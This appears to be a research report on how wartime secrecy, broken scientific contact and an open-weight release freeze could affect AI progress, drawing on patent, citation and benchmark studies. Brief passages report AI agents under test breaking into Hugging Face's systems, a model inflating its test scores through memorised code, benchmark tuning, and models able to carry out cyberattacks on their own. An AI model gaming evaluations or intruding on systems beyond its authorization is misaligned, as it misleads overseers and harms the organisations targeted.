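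In 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to Commerce Department control. New rules overtook both cases in January 2000. Companies could now sell most strong encryption abroad after a single government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The NSA had also changed its position, and *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the agency supported looser export rules in the late 1990s. The lawsuits added pressure, but lost sales and the spread of foreign products probably mattered more.

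### Why control failed, and what a war might have changed

The NSA could control people who needed something from the government, such as a defence contract, a military grant or a place in a federal standard. It had much less control over IBM, which could sell to banks, or over university researchers, who had tenure, civilian grants and journals willing to publish their work. The leading AI companies resemble IBM in this respect, though they need government approval for some things IBM didn't, such as exporting advanced chips to data centres abroad.

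Publication also did less damage than the NSA had expected. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted that the agency would lose its technical advantage as the rest of the world learned. Inman later said that foreign governments took up the new methods more slowly than he had feared. Late in life he said that, if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly strong encryption could protect American companies, because foreign thieves had taken designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft. Inman had reason to present his record as director well, but this admission goes against his earlier policy.

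All of this happened in peacetime, though the Soviet Union was a serious adversary. In his 1977 memorandum to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman accepted that tight control of cryptography had been very useful in the Second World War, because the Allies could improve their own codes while denying the same methods to the enemy. He argued that circumstances had changed because businesses now needed encryption as well.

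A war could have restored support for secrecy. Gregory Breit had persuaded 237 journals to accept voluntary censorship in about a year, when most American physicists already wanted to help defeat Germany. If a war had created similar feeling, Inman might have got his bill through Congress, and Davida might not have found reporters eager to print his complaint. Researchers might have joined the NSA instead of arguing with it, as mathematicians had joined Bletchley Park.

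Even then, the government couldn't have recalled the RSA reports that MIT had already mailed, and it would have needed foreign journals and software makers to cooperate. Allies might have agreed, as journals in Britain and France had stopped printing fission research in 1939. Neutral countries would have had less reason to, and a single willing publisher there would have been enough to keep a method public.

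## Statistical studies of wartime secrecy and broken scientific contact

Nuclear physics, radar and cryptography each went secret only once, so nobody can say how far the same work would have got in the open. Economists have tried to get around this by comparing how firms, scientists or regions did after wartime events that hit some harder than others. Most of these studies are about people who lost access to knowledge or the right to share it, but one is about places where a government spent heavily on research.

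### Secret patents in the Second World War

George Davida's 1978 secrecy order was based on a 1951 law that had replaced a wartime one. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and a year later it set the penalties that Davida would face. Reviewers from four wartime agencies read the applications that examiners had flagged. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, or about one for every 25 patent filings. It lifted some early, mostly in 1945, and most of the rest on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

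The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to study how compulsory secrecy affects the firms subject to it and later inventors. From wartime records he identified 8,475 of the secret patent applications, 6,353 of which were eventually granted. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government exempted them from the mass release.

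Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because the reviewers had picked out important inventions. Secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. (Examiners supplied most citations then, and they listed earlier patents that resembled the new one, so a citation shows that somebody later worked on something similar, whether or not they had read the earlier patent.) Gross instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 came out within months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and others of the same type, and checked whether it changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He ran the same test on patents that the reviewers had read and decided not to restrict.

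Across all firms, the length of secrecy made no measurable difference to later citations. It did matter for inventors without a contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main agency for wartime research contracts. Relative to similar patents, their secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940. On average, 86% of patents from inventors without a contract were cited at least once. Patents that the reviewers had let through showed no such pattern.

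The missing citations were mostly from other firms. The difference showed up in patents filed three or four years after the original application and faded in later ones. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. Inventors eventually took up the ideas, so secrecy only delayed this work. Gross found no clear effect on whether a patent received many citations.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross looked at Du Pont, which had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. He searched the company's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from unreviewed patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one firm and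 can't show whether customers found substitutes elsewhere.

Owners also changed what they worked on. Among firms without an OSRD contract, one whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one that had received very few secrecy orders, allowing for their pre-war records. The gap was still about 26 points in the late 1950s. Small firms reacted most, and contractors showed no clear reaction. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, but Gross thinks a real cut in research is more likely, because a switch to trade secrets should have been strongest among large firms.

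The orders did keep inventions out of public view. Gross tracked new technical words from patent titles in later patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. This tests only public knowledge, since a foreign agent who copied a secret application would leave no trace in either collection.

American patents carried no printed list of citations until February 1947, so the data leave out any follow-on patent issued earlier. The estimates also apply only to the patents under secrecy. Secrecy orders covered 4% of applications, so a loss of 13 percentage points on every secret patent would have lowered the share of all patents with any citation by about half a point. Orders were far more common in some fields, and 38% of radar patents from applications filed between 1939 and 1945 had been secret. The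 most restricted fields grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross doesn't claim to know whether they would have grown faster without the orders.

### Science after 1914

The First World War is the closest parallel to a break between the United States and China because it cut contact between two groups of countries that both had strong science. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how this affected research. Using date stamps on journals in Harvard's library, they found that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926. No German delegates attended the International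 Congresses of Mathematicians in 1920 and 1924.

The share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to work from the author's own country. Authors probably didn't know about the newer enemy papers, rather than avoiding them out of hostility, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before. Scientists in neutral countries showed no such fall in citations to foreign work.

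To measure the effect on output, the economists followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. Some fields had relied heavily on the best research from the enemy camp, and others on research from home. American biochemists, for instance, had drawn on German work, and American biologists mainly on American and British work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Physicists in Italy had relied on research from the enemy camp more than almost any other group, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that cited only research from home.

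"The best research" here means the top 1% of papers by citations received since. When the economists widened the definition to the top 3%, the estimated effect fell by more than half, and it shrank again at 5%. Much of the harm therefore came from losing a small number of outstanding papers.

In fields that relied on foreign research, a scientist's chance of publishing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination had been about one in a thousand each year. In fields like American biochemistry, the estimated fall was as large as that, so the chance effectively disappeared. Because the sample contains only 234 nominees, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Scientists in these fields also coined fewer new technical terms, and their terms appeared less often in American patents 15 to 30 years later. One new term of the period, "magnetron", later appeared more than 9,500 times in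 patents. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the other half, but a smaller share of their previous output.

War disrupts research in many ways besides delaying journals, but the estimates held up when the economists allowed for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. A harder problem is that scientists who relied on research from allied countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who relied on enemy research. On the top 1% measure, the difference between the two losses isn't statistically clear. The method also can't show how much science as a whole lost, because it measures losses relative to scientists like the American biologists, who were living through the same war. Even so, the dependent fields hadn't caught up by 1930, four years after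 the boycott ended.

### Cheap copies of German books

A government can also widen access to an enemy's knowledge. During the Second World War the United States allowed cheap American copies of German science books, and Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied the results in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021). Iaria and colleagues cite an early version as evidence that intellectual property makes it more expensive to build on existing knowledge. They also cite a finding that American inventors patented more in the 1930s because the United States had forced the licensing of German patents after the First World War. In both cases easier access led to more follow-on work, which is consistent with the losses after 1914.

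The book programme is a weaker guide to the effects of classification than the other studies. It changed the price of books already in print, whereas classification stops people from reading material at all. Books also tend to contain settled results, while the harm after 1914 came largely from losing the newest and best papers.

### Research contracts and what they left behind

The OSRD, which also sponsored the Radiation Laboratory, made one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions it funded to study how the spending affected the places and technologies that received it. Clusters of technology firms grew across the country, with more high-tech jobs and new high-tech companies, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently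 towards the technologies the office had funded.

Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effect partly to agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled workers to gather where others already are. It is therefore hard to infer a national gain from the local ones, because an engineer who moves to Boston has left somewhere else. The office also chose contractors for their existing abilities, so places that were already strong might have grown anyway. A change in the direction of invention also does not necessarily mean an increase in its amount.

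Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to repeat the wartime effort often invoke the Manhattan Project, though it was one of dozens of programmes the OSRD started. The long-run estimates therefore reflect a broad spread of contracts with firms and universities more than one secret project.

### Why the results are compatible

| What happened | Study | Comparison | Estimated difference |
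|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced access | Iaria and colleagues | American biochemists and American biologists, after 1914 | About a third fewer papers a year |
| Reduced access | Iaria and colleagues | The same groups, papers worthy of a Nobel nomination | A fall as large as the whole pre-war chance |
| Reduced access | Iaria and colleagues | The same groups, new terms that later patents used | 0.05 standard deviations fewer, a small drop |
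| Reduced access | Gross | Secret patents of 1945 and 1940, inventors without a contract | 13 points more likely to receive a citation after the shorter secrecy |
| Reduced access | Gross | Firms without a contract, all applications in a field secret or very few | 40 points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 |
| Reduced access | Gross | Terms from secret and unreviewed patents in Du Pont's wartime catalogue | Almost none, against about 10% |
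| Secrecy together with a contract | Gross | Secret patents of 1945 and 1940, contractors | No detectable difference |
| Concentrated spending | Gross and Sampat | Places with more and less OSRD-funded invention | More high-tech firms and jobs until at least the 1970s |
| Concentrated spending | Gross and Sampat | Funded and other technologies | Lasting shift towards the funded ones |

The wartime harms and benefits to research in the table are relative. The studies of reduced access compare people who lost more access with people who lost less, and the study of spending compares places that received more money with places that received less. Both effects can occur in the same country in the same year. None of the studies measures their combined effect, so they don't show whether the war sped up or slowed down research overall.

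The contractors show how the two effects fit together. They worked under the same secrecy orders as everyone else, but the government was their customer, so they could still earn money from an invention they couldn't sell to the public. They could also ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers. A small firm with no contract had neither advantage. In the five-group example, contractors were inside the pool and the small firm was outside it.

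The gains from wartime contracts built up over decades, and the secrecy had ended for most of that time. The Patent Office had lifted the great majority of its secrecy orders by the end of 1945, and publishers were selling the Radiation Laboratory's books by 1947. The long-run estimates therefore describe heavy spending followed by reopening, which makes them poor evidence for the effects of a programme that stays secret.

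### Applying the estimates to AI

AI research differs from the science of 1914 and 1940 in ways that would make some of these effects larger and others smaller. The break in 1914 came mainly from stopping post and travel, but a reader in Beijing can now download an American preprint within minutes of its release. If a war restricted only conferences, visits and joint work, the loss would probably be smaller than the third that American biochemists lost, though not zero. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty today is recognising the best work among millions of papers, and that people learn to do so from leading scientists in person. Studies of recent tension between the United States and China measure a much milder break of this kind.

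Classification would stop authors from posting a paper at all. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940, and inventors needed a few more years to catch up. As with the radar designs of 1941, the same wait would matter more in AI because the field moves so fast.

Computing power also matters more to AI research than equipment did to science then. Iaria and colleagues cite research finding that people counted for more than physical capital in scientific production. If chips are the main limit on AI labs, losing access to other people's ideas should hurt them less than it hurt a biochemist in 1915, and concentrated spending could bring larger short-run gains. The lasting regional gains might be smaller, because a data centre employs few people and doesn't need to be near the researchers who use it.

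A handful of large companies do most frontier work in AI. In a war the government would probably become their customer, so Gross's results for big firms and contractors suggest that secrecy would do them little harm. Researchers outside those companies could be hurt more than the inventors of the 1940s were, because restricting the few labs that produce most of the best work would cut everyone else off from it. After 1914, losing access to the best work did the most damage. The loss would be smaller where companies already hold back much of their research, as the leading American ones do.

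## Measurement: how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and what a release freeze would change

A wartime release freeze would affect people who already trail the leading closed models. The best open-weight model today can do roughly what those models could do some months ago, and this delay is called the open-weight lag. Outsiders would lose more from a freeze if the lag were short than if it were many years.

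### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, because it scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175.

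The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over a longer period using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months when the open model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

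Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Its October 2025 estimates were slightly smaller, at an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolated the lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe this forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model's lag, measured on a different index, was 93 days.

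Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging several years of models by one set of tests, because each test suits the models of its time. Once the leading models score near the maximum on a test, the others can catch up on it while still trailing on harder tasks.

The lag also depends on the task and on the user's equipment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes Firefox and advocates open models, put the general lag at 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. But few people can run the models behind that figure, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the best open-weight model that fitted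 on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fitted on one graphics card scored 23 below. A small university group is therefore further behind than the headline figures suggest.

### Cyberattacks

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for cyberattacks, because they want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that can carry one out. The range of four to seven months that Hedlin cites comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

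AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks without help. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

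AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

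Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That suggests a lag of about four months, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated about the same. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index of cyber tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

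The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests, and they may also count different closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a lag measured from April would be longer than one measured from the day ordinary customers could buy an equally strong model.

Open-weight models did not trail closed ones in one recent test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and ran seven models on them inside its own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, was the only model of the seven to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic, so the test doesn't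 cover the whole frontier.

### Benchmark tuning and distillation

A developer can train a model on material that resembles the public tests, or choose between versions by their public scores. Either practice raises the scores by more than it raises general ability. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones and gives it as a reason why four months may be too short. (Its other reason is that closed labs don't always release their best models.)

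*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concludes that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch's average to nearly eight months, though nobody has checked whether it holds for Epoch's index. Private tests can also overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should.

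Models can also score higher by remembering code from training. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot what the testers changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory inflates scores on both sides and doesn't necessarily make the measured lag shorter.

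A lab can distill a strong closed model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives the lab's model some of the stronger model's abilities without the research that produced them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to distill American models. Several of the leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress came from distillation.

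If distillation is common, the measured lag partly reflects the time it takes to copy a model once it goes on sale. The lag would then be a weaker measure of the research gap between labs, and a lab that lost access to the closed models would fall behind faster than its past lag suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation and that Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to the article, the lag could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six before. A war would probably cut off both the closed models' outputs and the chips more completely than these measures do.

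### Who depends on open weights

Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, because an API returns only answers. AISI cites its own Model Transparency team's work as an example of safety research that requires them. Published weights also stay the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw the model behind its API. After a freeze, results from open-weight models would apply less and less to the systems then in use.

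American companies depend on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining this use and published a joint report on 20 November 2026, with three companies as case studies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models.

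The committees also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This share is counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

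These numbers don't measure how much American business relies on Chinese models. The committees call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". OpenRouter's customers choose a model for each request and often look for the cheapest, while firms that contract directly with OpenAI don't appear in the data, so 60% may be too high for the economy as a whole. But firms that run downloaded models on their own servers don't appear either, and the committees think actual use could be much larger than such data show. Token counts also don't measure spending, and closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The committees' price comparison leaves out what it costs a firm to run a model itself. The two chairmen also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, which gives them a reason to stress how far the models have spread.

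A freeze would leave Airbnb's assistant running but stop the company from moving to a better version. Cursor's maker may stop using Chinese models even without a freeze. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company told the committees it was considering phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. At the time, the committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon published Ergo's weights eleven days later, and by Raschka's measure Ergo trails the best closed models by about six months.

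Defenders use open-weight models as well. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A company can run such a model on its own machines, so records of an attack stay there and no outside provider can cut off access during the attack. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model during a break-in and few hospitals do.

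### A one-year freeze

If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model four months behind trails by 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. That rate is close to the roughly 13 points a year implied by Epoch's scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (159.4). If every developer stopped releasing weights for a year while the closed labs continued as before, the gap would grow by 14 points to about 18.7, and the lag would grow from four months to sixteen. In April 2026, a gap of about that many points separated GPT-5.5 Pro from gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller open-weight model that OpenAI had released the previous August.

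Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, compared with the 4.7 implied by a four-month lag. The difference comes mostly from Epoch's lenient rule for estimating the lag, which counts an open model as level with a closed one when it is only plausibly so. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, or 7 points at 14 points a year, which is close to the measured gap. Starting from 8 points, a one-year freeze would leave a gap of 22. The length of the freeze matters more than the starting gap, because each year adds 14 points whether outsiders begin four months behind or eight.

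The calculation assumes that the closed labs keep their pace, that nobody improves the models already in circulation, and that no supplier breaks the freeze. The last assumption affects the result most. The table starts from a four-month lag and changes one thing at a time.

| During the year | Rise of the frontier | Rise of the best open-weight model | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 14 | 14 | 4.7 |
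| Every developer stops | 14 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Every developer stops, and the frontier slows by half | 7 | 0 | 11.7 |
| The leading open-weight developer goes on as before | 14 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Only a developer six months behind goes on | 14 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| The leading open-weight developer goes on at half speed | 14 | 7 | 11.7 |

A single supplier that keeps releasing open weights would undo nearly all of the freeze for anyone who can download and run its models. If the Chinese labs stopped releasing models and Amazon stayed as far behind the frontier as it is now, users would rely on the old Chinese models for about two months, until Amazon's overtook them. After that, they would be about six months behind the frontier instead of four. A lab in a third country could do the same as Amazon if its government allowed it.

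But the supplier would probably struggle to keep up. Open-weight developers learn from one another's releases, and some may learn from closed models through distillation, so a developer working alone in wartime could well fall to half speed. The gap would then be 11.7 points after a year, the same as if every release had stopped and the frontier had slowed. An observer therefore can't tell from the size of the gap whether outsiders are doing well or the frontier is doing badly.

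People would also keep improving the frozen models, as Anysphere has already done with Kimi K2.5. That would raise the zeros in the table by an amount nobody has measured.

### What closed labs would lose

One can argue that a release freeze would hardly affect the frontier. The leading closed labs have no need to download models weaker than their own, and where distillation happens between the two sides, open-weight developers are copying the closed labs. The closed labs might even gain from a freeze. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that open-weight models will destroy the closed labs' profit margins if they stay nearly as good at a fraction of the price. A freeze would remove that cheap competition, and the labs could spend the extra income on research, as one would expect from Schumpeter's argument about monopoly.

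A lab can trail on an overall score and still be ahead on particular methods. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly eleven times as many, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower. If the GPT-5 figure is roughly right, Moonshot either had more efficient methods, which its rivals could learn from, or had copied much of the ability from stronger models, in which case rivals would lose little by never seeing its weights. Outsiders can't yet tell how much each contributed.

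Closed labs seldom disclose which methods they have borrowed, so direct evidence is scarce. In 2021 researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi published rotary position embedding, a way of representing where each word stands in a text, along with models that used it. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the release showed that the model used the same method. Anysphere's coding model, a closed product built on a Chinese open-weight model, is an even plainer case. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August 2026, and according to Mint the Cursor team has helped to train Grok. SpaceX therefore now employs people who gained some of their experience working with a Chinese model.

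Zhuiyi published its idea in a paper, so a freeze on weights alone would not have stopped it. Released weights also show that a method works in a finished model, and they let a rival test it without repeating the training. Companies tend to publish a technical report when they release a model, and they would have less reason to write one about a model they kept private, so a freeze would reduce publication somewhat even if the law did not restrict papers.

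Over one year the closed labs would probably lose little, because they have their own researchers and most of the outside work they draw on would already be published. The loss would grow in later years, as fewer outsiders had recent models to experiment with. Suppose a fifth of the frontier's yearly gain comes from open-weight developers' ideas, and a freeze stops all of them. The frontier would then rise by 11.2 points a year instead of 14, and the gap after one year would be about 15.9 points instead of 18.7. The gap would be smaller only because the closed labs had slowed, and outsiders would be no better off.

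## Records of papers and conferences: scientific contact between the United States and China

Scientific papers list their authors' employers, so anyone with a large database can count papers with authors in both the United States and China. These counts show how much direct cooperation a war could still end. American pressure on scientific ties with China began in peacetime, so studies of the years since 2018 also suggest what researchers lose without that cooperation.

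### Papers with authors in both countries

*The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, an article in Wired, found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or just under 3%, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The share was about the same in 2024, at 134 of 4,497.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a large research index. She found that joint US-Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, puts the peak for a wider group of critical technologies in the same year, though the United States remained China's largest research partner.

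*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, half of them from conferences. American papers became more likely to have a Chinese co-author over time, but Chinese papers have become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017. The two shares can move in opposite directions when one country's output grows much faster. For example, if each country publishes 1,000 papers and 100 of them are joint, the joint share is 10% for both. If American output then rises to 1,200, Chinese output to 2,000 and joint papers to 150, the American share rises to 12.5% and the Chinese share falls to 7.5%.

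More recent data suggest that the slowdown has reached machine learning as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the proportion of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic also kept researchers from travelling at that time, so politics may explain only part of the change.

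### Each country's share of the field

China now publishes far more AI research than any other country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI publications in 2025 at about 36%. The other major producers together had 46%, down from 54% in 2021.

These totals include much minor work, so the leading conferences are a better guide to research that other scientists will use. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, examined every paper accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor of any region. They took authors' institutions from profiles on OpenReview, the conference's submission website, and these may be out of date.

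AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) covers the 2026 meeting of another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and takes institutions from the papers themselves. Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on papers presented as posters and 30% on the 4% of papers that reviewers chose for talks. The American shares were about 30% for posters and 40% for talks. China therefore has a small lead in volume, and the United States has a small lead in the work that reviewers rate most highly.

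### Contact that co-authorship misses

Co-authorship measures only one kind of contact, in which researchers work and publish together. A researcher in Beijing can also learn from Americans by downloading their preprint, running its code and improving the method, without ever writing to them. American researchers may then learn from the improved method in the same way.

Wired tried to measure some of this by searching the NeurIPS 2025 papers for well-known models and methods. The transformer architecture, which Google researchers published in 2017 and most language models use, appeared in 292 papers with authors from Chinese institutions. Meta's Llama models appeared in 106 of those. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. These numbers are rough, because some of the 63 may also have had Chinese co-authors and a paper can mention a model without depending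 on it. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, told Wired that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed".

People also take knowledge with them when they move. If a Chinese student takes a doctorate in California and stays, her papers count as American, even if she did her earlier training in Beijing. Liu Tie-Yan, who spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research arm, now runs an institute in Beijing. NeurIPS invited him to give the opening talk in Sydney in December 2026. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the conference's main venue.

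Citations can show influence between researchers who never meet. Across all the sciences, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that both countries prefer to cite their own research, and that Chinese authors cite American work far more readily than American authors cite Chinese work. American authors show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. The imbalance may be smaller in AI, since American researchers can hardly study open-weight models without using Chinese ones. Citations also miss borrowing by companies that don't publish.

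### What the China Initiative did

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Only a small share of its cases included espionage charges. Many were against researchers accused of taking federal money without disclosing all their Chinese positions and income. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

The China Initiative frightened many people whom prosecutors never charged. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61%, was to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative.

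Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation*, measured the effect of American policy on researchers in China. Using Scopus, a database of 78 million publications, they compared 23,662 scientists who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. The two groups had published at similar rates before 2018. After adjusting for field, seniority and earlier record, the economists treated any gap that opened after 2018 as the effect of American policy. Their estimate covers all the restrictions of that year, including investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

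Papers with American co-authors fell by about 7%, and those in the top 5% of journals fell by about 14%. The affected scientists found new partners outside the United States, but on average their co-authors had weaker publication records than before. They published only slightly fewer papers in total, but their yearly citations fell by 6% and their papers in top journals by about 9%. Losses were largest for the best researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Iaria and colleagues found that losses were similarly concentrated after 1914, when scientists lost access to the best foreign papers.

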